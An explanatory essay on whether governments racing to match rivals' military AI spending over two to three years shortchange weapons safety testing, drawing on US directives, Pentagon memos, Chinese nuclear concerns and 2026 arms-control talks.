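# Matching a Rival's Military AI Spending: Short-Term Arms Races and Their Effect on Safety Testing

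## What matching a rival means, and how weapons are normally tested

Military AI is software that performs tasks such as recognising targets, planning or steering for armed forces, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Governments that buy it often argue that a rival has a lead, or soon will, and that they have two or three years to close the gap. Critics worry that a weapon that must reach troops by a fixed date may be tested less. Assessing that concern requires some terms from the study of arms races and from the engineering of weapons tests.

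### Military AI and autonomy

Much military AI does not fire weapons. In June 2026 the Pentagon (the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) announced new AI tools for battle management and decision support. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer described a network of AI agents that would bring commanders information faster while leaving targeting decisions to people. Autonomy is a separate property: a system's ability to carry out a task, up to selecting and attacking a target, without a person directing each step. An unarmed camera drone that flies itself along a route, for example, has a lot of autonomy.

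*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has picked. For example, if an operator sends a missile against one particular formation of tanks, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself over the last few kilometres. A missile sent to look for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a type of tank does not count as a specific group.

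The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons that kill, contrary to a number of news reports. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a March 2026 note, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without anyone standing by to approve each shot.

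Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that these definitions need an update because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. This matters in practice because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, as well as unarmed platforms, mines and cyber tools. On a plain reading, a program that gives an officer a list of targets needs none of the special approvals that an autonomous drone needs, even though it can influence who gets hit.

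### Arms races, matching and the security dilemma

In an arms race, two or more states increase their military strength unusually fast, each partly in response to the others. Budget figures can show how fast, but it is much harder to establish that the states are responding to each other, because that is a claim about motives. For example, two armies that saw cheap drones destroy tanks in Ukraine may both order drones in the same year without reacting to each other.

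Matching is a narrower idea that means setting one's own spending or capability by what a rival has or is expected to have. Politicians use this or similar words for quite different policies. A government can match a rival's spending, raising its budget because the rival raised its own. Equal spending need not buy equal forces, because prices and wages differ between countries. A government can also match a capability, building a drone swarm because the rival has one, whatever each side pays. Or it can respond with something different, such as jammers, interceptors or thicker shelters, which may cost a tenth as much as the swarm or ten times as much.

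These policies show up in different evidence. Two budgets that rise together are weak evidence that either side copied the other's weapons, and counting each side's drones won't show whether a state spent its money on jamming them instead. A minister may also cite the rival's drone numbers to request more money, then buy counter-drone guns. If all of this counts as "matching", almost any purchase looks like a response.

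Such responses can escalate even when nobody wants a war, a problem the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. State A buys weapons for its own safety. State B cannot be sure what A intends, sees that A could now do it more harm, and buys weapons too, which leaves A less safe than before. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Military AI seems to make them hard to tell apart. An analyst can count launch tubes in satellite photographs but cannot see whether a drone's software lets it pick its own targets, which an update can change overnight.

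The model, and everything built on it, depends on the assumption that both sides mainly want to be safe. If B plans to attack, A's alarm is justified, and arming may deter the attack. The dilemma explains how a harmless rival can come to look dangerous, but it doesn't help us decide whether a particular rival is harmless.

### Why the horizon is two to three years

A planning horizon is how far ahead a decision-maker counts costs and benefits. The US budget calendar alone extends it to about two years. Fiscal 2027, for example, began on 1 October 2026, but the armed services started planning for it roughly two years earlier and worked out their detailed programmes during 2025. The law requires the President to send Congress a budget request by the first Monday in February, and Congress is supposed to pass the spending bills before October.

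Congress often fails to pass the defence budget before the fiscal year starts. In December 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, the White House was still pressing for its fiscal 2027 defence request and seeking exemptions in the next stopgap bill. Stopgap bills continue the previous year's funding and generally bar new programmes, so a new drone project has to wait. Once Congress has provided the money, the Pentagon normally has two years to commit research funds and three to commit most procurement funds. It can sometimes move faster, for example by shifting money between accounts mid-year. Under the ordinary process, though, an official who sees a rival's new weapon today will sign contracts for a response in about two years, and so has to plan for what the rival is forecast to have by then.

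Political careers follow a similar timescale. Twenty-eight US secretaries of defense served between September 1947 and January 2025, an average of about two years and nine months each. Britain had seven defence secretaries between May 2010 and July 2024, or about two years each. Members of the US House of Representatives face election every two years. An official who expects to be gone in three years has a reason to favour results that arrive in two, and a weapon's hidden faults may well surface under a successor. These incentives do not establish that any given official acted on them. The argument also fits some countries less well, such as China, where the government plans in five-year cycles and leaders face no competitive elections.

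A horizon of two to three years is plausible for the code in a weapon, but much less so for the hull, engine or factory that the code depends on. A warship or combat aircraft commonly takes a decade or more to design and build, then serves for decades. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in its 24th annual assessment of weapon programmes that earlier Pentagon reforms had left in place "slow, linear development approaches". Software can change in weeks, and a Pentagon instruction described in ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* directs programmes to organise for a continuous flow of releases instead of the traditional development phases. A target-recognition model can go through several generations in two to three years, which is too little time to produce a new class of ship.

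### One weapon's path to the field

A drone might circle over an area, search for air-defence radars and dive on any that its software recognises, with no operator confirming the target. The senior review in Directive 3000.09 does not apply while engineers are still working on such a drone in the laboratory or flying it in field experiments, as Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, explained when the 2023 text came out. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still at that experimental stage.

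Formal development is the first gate. For the largest programmes it begins at a decision point called Milestone B, and for others after the preliminary design review. Three people must approve the drone before then: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They have to verify, among other things, that

- commanders and operators can exercise judgment over the use of force;
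- the drone will finish its attack within a set time and area, and otherwise break off or ask for further instructions;
- the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- plans exist to test its reliability under realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The next stage, developmental testing, is meant to find faults during design and show that the drone meets its specification. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, it must include repeated cyber tests and an analysis of unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that they can reprogram it quickly on new data.

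The legal review runs alongside testing and draws on its results. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's parties to determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are parties. The United States is not, but its own directives require a similar review. For the imaginary drone, lawyers would want to know whether it can tell a military radar from one at a civilian airport. They cannot learn this from the design documents, so poor test data leads to a poor legal opinion. Article 36 does not prescribe a review method, provide for outside inspection or require states to publish their conclusions.

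In operational testing, ordinary troops use the drone in realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's test office, oversees this work independently of the programmes and reports to Congress. The office approves the test plans of major programmes and of others on its oversight list. Under US law, a major programme cannot enter full-rate production until initial operational testing is complete. A cheap drone may never be put on the oversight list. It must still be tested, however it is bought, but the service that wants it then does most of the judging.

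A second senior review comes before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the research chief's place. Measures that were only planned at the first review must now be in place. Testers must have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, lawyers must have finished their review, and somebody must be monitoring for changes in the data and surroundings that could cause failures. The directive defines "fielding" as making a weapon available for operational use, even if it is officially a prototype, but excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A unit taking an "experimental" drone into a combat zone would be a borderline case.

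Testing should continue after delivery. New versions of the software need checks that safety features still work, and a large enough change may require another full operational test. Practice is less consistent. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use. Monitoring is a well-known requirement, but ten projects, some of them at an early stage, cannot represent the full set.

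Semi-autonomous weapons need neither senior review. The same is true of autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, and of operator-supervised ones that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles, or deployed drones against incoming equipment such as missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) counts this waiver among the directive's significant loopholes, and a government that believes its rival is two years from a decisive lead might well see urgent need everywhere. However, the waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality stay in force. A section drafted for a US defence bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would require the Secretary to give notice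 of such waivers.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the reviews have mattered. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through one, but that statement is now old. The text itself may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, though no public report of a new version had appeared by early December 2026.

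The directive also sets no minimum number of days or trials. Its glossary describes minimising failures as reducing the risk of unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It gives no figure, so the standard can loosen as the mission seems more urgent. Published durations for single steps are rare. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a counter-drone memo of September 2026 calls for legal reviews within 10 days of the lawyers receiving the information they need. That limit may have changed, since Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a revised text in November.

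### Why learned software is harder to test

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit rules, so a tester can read the rules, work out which cases they cover and check each one. Learned software gets its behaviour from examples. The radar-hunting drone would carry a model trained on thousands of recorded radar signals or images. No line of the model's code defines a radar, so testers have to predict what it will do from how it has behaved so far.

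Such inference requires many trials. Suppose testers run the drone *n* times, independently and under the same mix of conditions, and see no failures. They can then be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Thirty flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the drone fails less than once in a thousand flights, they need about 3,000 flights without a failure. Few programmes can afford that many flights with live aircraft, so they use simulation, and the result then depends on how accurate the simulator is.

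Even 3,000 flights can't show how a model will perform in conditions they didn't include. A model trained on recordings from a desert may misread the same radar in snow, or near a factory whose machinery emits on nearby frequencies. In most engineering, systems run into such gaps by chance, but in war an enemy looks for them, using decoys and altered signals. The enemy also has good reason to hide its most effective methods until the fighting starts.

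Updates add a second difficulty, because retraining a model to fix one error can change its behaviour on cases it used to get right. If the developer releases a new version every two weeks and a proper retest takes two months, the version in the field will never have been fully tested. The directive calls for weapons that can be reprogrammed rapidly and for changes to be tested, and these two requirements conflict here. Automated test suites help, at least with failures that someone has already anticipated.

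Testing each drone separately would also miss failures that arise when drones interact. A drone that works well alone may repeat a neighbour's false alarm, and the neighbour may then treat the second report as confirmation. Ten drones that share data form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950, not counting interactions with the enemy's machines.

### Five ways in which review can shrink

"Less testing" can mean several things, because a programme may lose one kind of scrutiny while keeping the others. The table lists five measures and the records that would show a change in each.

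| Measure | What shrinks | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The months between first test and fielding | Planned and actual schedules |
| Test events | The number of flights, firings or simulated runs | Test plans and test reports |
| Conditions | The range of weather, terrain, jamming, targets and enemy tactics | The scope of test plans, and limits on later use |
| Independence | The distance between the testers and the people who want the weapon | Who designs, runs and pays for the tests |
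| Power to stop | The authority to hold back a weapon that tested badly | Waivers, rules on who can overrule whom |

Elapsed time is the easiest measure of testing to find, but also the easiest to misread. A programme with good simulators can run more tests in six months than an older one ran in three years, and waiting for spare parts can add months in which no testing happens. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports 13 recommendations from the GAO for speeding up delivery through better testing. A shorter schedule alone is therefore weak evidence that testing was less thorough, but it is a reason to check how many tests were run and under what conditions.

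The number of test runs can mislead, because 3,000 runs over the same clear desert are reported as 3,000 even though they test the same conditions. Testing in a narrower range of conditions does the least harm when commanders accept matching limits on use, so that a drone tested only in deserts flies only over deserts. Commanders may not keep to those limits in a war.

A tester's independence and power to stop a weapon depend more on people than on data. A tester whose promotion is up to the programme manager may run every planned flight and still describe the results too favourably. An independent tester may criticise the results but have no power to keep the drone from reaching a unit. Rules can shift that power without changing the tests. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the counter-drone memo of September 2026 requires an official who rejects a request to sign an explanation and send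 it to a joint task force, which makes refusing more work than before.

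## The reasons governments give for matching

Governments explain their military AI spending in speeches, strategy papers and memos. These texts are good evidence of the reasons officials chose to give in public, but weaker evidence of their actual motives. The most detailed ones come from the United States, where officials argued for speed three times between 2023 and 2026, giving quite different reasons each time.

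### Three American arguments for speed

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of autonomous drones and other uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* reports that she told an industry conference that China's biggest advantage was its mass of ships, missiles and people. She said the United States would respond with its own mass of platforms that were "small, smart, cheap, and many". The Department of War's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) reports that in a second speech nine days later, she said China had spent 20 years building forces designed to blunt American advantages, and that the Pentagon would not ask for new money in fiscal 2024.

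Hicks argued that cheap drones could offset China's larger numbers of conventional weapons. She did not claim that China was ahead in autonomous weapons, and her argument would hold even if China built no drones. Paul Scharre (2023) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave Congress a related reason that October. He said that the unit cost of American ships and aircraft had risen for decades, so the forces could buy fewer of them, and that only large numbers of low-cost systems would supply the mass needed in a war in the western Pacific.

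Hicks also promised that the new weapons would be "safe and reliable". *Move Fast and Scale*, a June 2026 history of the initiative by Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, quotes a later speech in which she denied that Replicator involved concurrency, the practice of starting production or fielding before testing ends. She said the time was saved on paperwork. A regional command, the Joint Staff and a service would confirm a requirement together on one secure call, whereas before, each had sent a memo to the next and waited weeks.

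Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, made a different case in the AI strategy memo of the Department of War (2026), which he signed on 9 January 2026. He argued roughly that AI will redefine military affairs over the next decade, and that this change is a race driven by the pace of commercial AI in the United States. In his view, the US armed forces already lead and must build on that lead. Because "speed wins" in a race, he argued, the Pentagon should measure how fast it deploys AI and treat that speed as a decisive variable. It must therefore accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

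Alignment usually means how well an AI system does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth does not define it, so "imperfect alignment" could cover anything from a chatbot's wrong answer about travel expenses to a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle. The memo applies to both ends of that range. One of its seven lead projects gives commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff, and another develops AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

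The memo also names no rival country and gives no estimate of any rival's effort. Hegseth writes of "adversaries" and an "AI arms race", but he wants to keep pace with American companies. He orders officials to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, promising to "match the velocity of America's AI industry". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* interprets the policy as treating delay as a strategic risk. This version of the argument has no natural stopping point, because a government trying to stay ahead in an open-ended race, unlike one trying to catch up with a rival, cannot say when it has finished.

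Hegseth made the third argument on 30 September 2026, when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM), a four-star command planned for October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that he presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. He said the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt", and that no single type of drone would win wars. Vincent's report does not mention China among Hegseth's reasons.

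The Ukrainian argument has the firmest factual basis of the three because it relies on weapons that both sides use every day. It also gives the least support for a large purchase by a fixed date. If drones become obsolete within months, a stockpile bought this year may be of little use in a war two years from now, and the money might be better spent on factories and software teams that can change a design quickly.

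### China's goals and fears

Chinese military writers divide modern warfare into three stages. Mechanised warfare depends on tanks, ships and aircraft, and "informationised" warfare depends on sensors and networks. In "intelligentised" warfare, weapons and command systems use AI. In its 2019 defence white paper, China said that intelligentised warfare was "on the horizon", that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries, and that it faced a growing technological gap. It also accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority". In October 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee told the PLA to speed up all three kinds of modernisation together and to meet its goal for 2027, the centenary of its founding.

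The public texts do not define that goal in terms an outsider could check. American officials have often linked it to Taiwan. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Xi Jinping had told the PLA to be ready by 2027 to invade successfully, but that Xi had not necessarily decided to invade in that or any other year. American planners thus came to treat the readiness date China had set for its own forces as a deadline.

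On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published a review of more than 100 studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers. According to 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese summary of the review, the researchers fear that American AI could find, track and help destroy China's nuclear missiles. China has about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia each deploy about 1,800. To deter a first attack, China relies on enough of its missiles surviving one to strike back. Fewer would survive if AI could combine satellite, radar and other sensor data quickly enough to catch a mobile launcher whenever it left its hiding place.

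Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that AI might cut American nuclear decision-making from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* explains that the change would come before the launch order, in the information that reaches decision-makers. China's leaders would then have to launch as soon as a warning comes in or risk losing their whole arsenal, according to Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*.

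These are fears and scenarios. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) notes that the review doesn't show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and contains no official statement from Beijing. China has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts and tested a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026, but Xi began the nuclear build-up about ten years ago, so the recent concern about AI can't explain most of it. Xi also chaired a meeting on military uses of AI in July, which at least suggests that the subject has reached the top of the government.

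American and Chinese officials and researchers therefore worry about different gaps. Hicks pointed to China's advantage in numbers, while the Chinese researchers point to American AI and the advanced chips behind it. Both may be right, but neither side can reassure the other by closing its own gap. Chinese researchers would still worry about their missiles, for example, if the United States built thousands of drones.

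### Britain and Russia

Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review, whose recommendations the government accepted in full, called Russia an immediate and pressing threat and China a sophisticated and persistent challenge. Citing the war in Ukraine, it made a shift towards autonomy and AI the immediate priority for changing the conventional forces. It also asked for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. The reviewers argued that autonomy would make a small army more lethal for its cost, and did not propose matching Russian quantities. Hicks had made a similar argument about drones and Chinese ships.

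Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Russia has also resisted new law on autonomous weapons, arguing in papers for the United Nations expert group on the subject that existing law is sufficient and that such weapons can be more accurate than human operators. In November 2026, Donald Trump made a remark much like Putin's, saying that "whoever wins SI wins" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). SI stands for superintelligence, his administration's name for AI.

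### The shared argument

Put together, the texts contain an argument with five premises:

1. The rival is investing in military AI or in forces that military AI could offset.
2. The capability will matter within the next few years.
3. A state that falls behind could not catch up later.
4. Money spent now will close the gap in time.
5. Delay is more dangerous than fielding systems that are not yet reliable.

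The conclusion is that the state should spend now and accept less testing if necessary. No single text contains all five premises in full, and some texts contradict the last one.

| Premise | Replicator speeches, 2023 | AI strategy memo, January 2026 | AUTOWARCOM speech, September 2026 | Chinese studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is investing | Yes, in ships, missiles and troops | Unnamed adversaries, no estimates | Points to current wars | Yes, in AI and chips |
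| Matters soon | Yes | "Over the next decade" | Already matters | Feared, no firm date |
| No catching up later | Not argued | Implied by the race | Not argued | Implied for nuclear forces |
| Money closes the gap in time | Yes, in 18 to 24 months | Yes, with first demonstrations in six months | Planned for October 2027 | Not argued |
| Delay is worse than unreliability | No | Yes | Not argued | No, some warn against haste |

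The first four premises support spending, and only the fifth supports cutting tests. A government can accept the first four and still test everything in full, as Hicks said she would. It can also accept only the fifth and shorten its tests for reasons unrelated to a rival's lead, for instance because it is already at war.

### The rival's effort and its timing

Hardly anyone disputes that China is investing in military technology, but there is disagreement about how much an American planner can conclude from that. A rival's spending does not show what the money achieves, and the published American arguments contain almost no estimates of Chinese military AI. According to Lebanon24's *صراع أميركا والصين حول الذكاء الإصطناعي.. هل يخلق حروباً تقودها الروبوتات؟*, a 2023 CNAS report listed several obstacles to China's plans, including Western technology controls and the chance that AI would give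 its leaders bad information. Planners have also misjudged gaps with rivals before, sometimes by a wide margin.

Defenders of matching reply that China discloses little, so outsiders could be underestimating its progress as well as overestimating it. The CNAS report itself warned that secrecy could produce a strategic surprise. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* also reported in September 2026 that American officials usually put Chinese AI models only a few months behind American ones. But a good commercial language model needs further development before it becomes a working weapon, so a small gap in models is weak evidence of a small gap in weapons.

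A rival's secrecy justifies hedging and spending more on intelligence, but it can't justify a particular sum, because any level of spending is consistent with an unknown threat. A planner's figure for the threat counts as an estimate only if the planner can say what evidence would lower it.

The second premise is easier to defend for some weapons than for others. Hicks and Sherman point out that Iran, Ukraine and Russia now produce tens of thousands of cheap drones a month, which many people thought unrealistic when Replicator began. But most of the small drones over the Ukrainian front fly perhaps 10 or 20 kilometres, often with a pilot steering them. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and the American base on Guam is more than 2,500 kilometres from Taiwan. Drones for that region need more range, which makes them more expensive and less expendable.

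Advocates can answer that Replicator always covered more than small quadcopters, since Hicks spoke of self-piloting ships and of drones launched from larger aircraft. But the CNAS report predicted that most effects of military AI would be gradual and narrow in the near and medium term, with revolutionary ones possible later. That forecast predates much of the recent progress in AI and drone warfare, but Hegseth, in his own memo, places the transformation "over the next decade", which fits poorly with a claim that the next two years will decide it.

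### Catching up now or later

The case for hurry depends mostly on the third premise, that a state that falls behind cannot catch up later. If it could, it could wait to see which systems work and copy those without paying for the leader's failures. Software seems to allow this, because models spread quickly and a state can lose a lead of a few months in a few months. A company can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation that American officials accuse Chinese firms of using.

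The third and fourth premises are also hard to reconcile. Hicks proposed to offset, in two years, an advantage that China had built over 20. If two years of effort can achieve that now, anyone making this argument has to explain why it could not do so in 2030.

A government might have at least three reasons to match a rival's spending now rather than later. War might start before the laggard catches up. The lead might compound, for example because the leader collects data from using its systems and improves them faster. Or the advantage might lie in something slow to build. The clearest example is industrial capacity, since a software update can't fix a shortage of motors and batteries. Hicks and Sherman write that DJI, a Chinese drone maker with state support, had nearly cornered the commercial market for small drones and many of their parts, so the Pentagon had to work around a Chinese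 supply chain for weapons meant to deter China.

The premise is therefore strongest for factories, chip plants and suppliers, which a two-year programme helps least because they take a long time to replace and need steady orders over many years. Software is quicker to change, so waiting probably does less harm there. China's nuclear fear is an exception, because if an enemy could find and destroy all of a state's missiles, that state might not get a chance to respond later. However, American AI would have to work almost perfectly against targets that can move and hide for this to happen.

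A simpler problem with the fourth premise, that money will close the gap in time, is how the deadline was chosen. Hicks and Sherman explain that Hicks's team looked for what the Pentagon could achieve in the 24 months between normal budget cycles. The first 12 months would draw on money in the existing budget or the pending request, and the next 12 on the fiscal 2025 request. They expected to need about $500 million for each half. In their account, China's build-up created the urgency, but the programme's length came from the American budget calendar, not from an estimate of when China would act. Press reports put deliveries by the August 2025 deadline in the hundreds of drones, well short of thousands.

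Fast purchases can work. Hicks and Sherman cite the mine-resistant trucks that Robert Gates, defense secretary from 2006 to 2011, rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan. Casualties among troops riding in them were about 75 per cent lower than in the Humvees they replaced. The GAO credited proven technology, minimal requirements and an overlap of production, testing and fielding. But the programme had an almost unlimited budget, and manufacturers already knew how to build the trucks. Hicks and Sherman describe it as an exception that did not involve emerging technology. Roadside bombs also quickly showed whether the trucks worked, and no peacetime drone programme can count on such feedback.

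Money spent now closes a gap only if the rival does not respond. Within days of Hicks's first speech, Chinese state television ran a segment about a "Replicator" plan against China. The broadcast shows that Beijing noticed, but not that it spent more in response.

### Delay against unreliability

Hegseth compares two risks in the memo without giving the size of either, though the choice depends heavily on both. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon needs six more months of testing, will be in service for about five years, and has a 2 per cent chance of facing a war each year. If the Pentagon skips the tests, it gains from having the weapon early only if war starts in those six months, a chance of about 1 per cent. It loses if the weapon still has faults that the tests would have found and war starts in the remaining four and a half years, which has a chance of about 9 per cent. Skipping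 the tests is then worthwhile only if the benefit of having the faulty weapon in an early war is more than about nine times the harm its faults would do in a later one.

Different assumptions reverse the answer. If engineers find and fix the faults within six months of when the tests would have ended, the two chances are equal. If the risk of war in the next six months is 10 per cent, skipping the tests looks even better. And if the faulty weapon is likely to hit its own side, having it early may be worse than having no weapon. Hegseth applies his rule to every weapon, though it could be right for one and badly wrong for another.

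His best reply is that faults show up faster in use than in testing. The memo calls for giving operators AI, gathering feedback "within days not years" and updating the AI faster than an enemy can adapt. Ukrainian units have improved drones in much this way, but they face an enemy who jams the drones every day, unlike a peacetime unit in Hawaii. American forces have gained some feedback from using drones in combat in the Middle East, but against different opponents from the one Replicator was meant to counter.

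The reply fails where a single error could be irreversible. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, told the New York Times that nobody is handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape everything leaders rely on to decide whether to launch. Two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false data and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command, and Al Bayan describes their study as a warning against haste. Some of the people with the most reason to fear how fast the United States is moving therefore reject the fifth premise, at least for command systems.

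### Restraint as an alternative

Even if all five premises were true, they would not be enough to justify matching. Two rivals who both fear falling behind might do better by agreeing to limits, so anyone arguing for matching has to show that such an agreement is out of reach or would not hold. Hegseth does not argue this in his memo, which mentions diplomacy only in connection with allies and partners.

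The first relevant agreement came in Lima on 16 November 2024. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that, according to the White House, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and for prudence in developing military AI. A Chinese government summary included the same point. The agreement required little of either side, because neither was known to want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. No formal talks on AI in nuclear decisions followed, according to the New York Times review.

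The second is less certain. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carries a vaguer Chinese account from the state news agency Xinhua. It says Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

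TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. They would have to decide which actions count as "major" and what human involvement means, since a commander who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in VOA's report that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

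Frudd reports that Bessent called the understanding and the race two very different matters and said of the race, "We must stay ahead." On that view, governments can restrain their use of AI while competing to build it. This is coherent, but it means that the understanding does nothing to slow spending. The understanding mainly bears on the fifth premise, since both leaders apparently accept that some human decisions are worth the time they take.

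The third effort took place in Geneva, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that a group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons but had not settled whether it would be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

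The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) relays reports that Russia dragged out the talks, and lists Ukraine, whose defence depends heavily on drones, among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol.

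The treaty's decisions need consensus, so any party can block them. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for a process outside the treaty. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions won treaties that way in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might create a norm but still leave American planners facing a China that it doesn't bind.

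Sceptics add that nobody could verify such a treaty, because outsiders can't see what a drone's software allows it to do. This is a serious problem for a ban on autonomy but matters much less for other measures. The Straits Times reports that security experts from both countries want limits that protect nuclear systems, a requirement that people control serious cyberattacks, and a hotline for incidents caused by autonomous AI systems. A hotline requires no inspection of code, and a state that has one loses little if its rival cheats.

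The record so far lends some support to officials who say they cannot rely on a treaty within two or three years. It does not show that restraint is impossible, partly because the governments that cite the lack of a treaty have helped cause it. Within about two days in November, the United States announced an understanding with China on human involvement and opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules on much the same subject.

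### Motives that the texts leave out

Speeches are poor evidence of motive because they are written for effect. Hicks and Sherman are unusually open about this. They drafted a press release and answers to likely questions before the programme was settled, and worked with intelligence experts on wording that would fit American messages to the PLA. They wanted the announcement to deter China, to rouse industry and Congress, and to make it hard for anyone in the Pentagon to weaken the plan. All three aims would have given them reason to stress the Chinese threat, whatever its size.

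In their account, China's military build-up is still the main motive, but there were others. In June 2023 an adviser proposed that the Pentagon's leaders unite behind one big project to force wider reform of how it buys weapons. She first called the idea a "Trojan Horse". The team then chose uncrewed systems from several candidates, partly because commanders in the Pacific had asked for them and partly because Hicks had long thought that the services neglected them. Hicks also saw the next five-year budget plan as the Biden administration's last major chance to fund autonomy, and hoped that the orders would revive an American drone sector that Chinese firms had crowded out.

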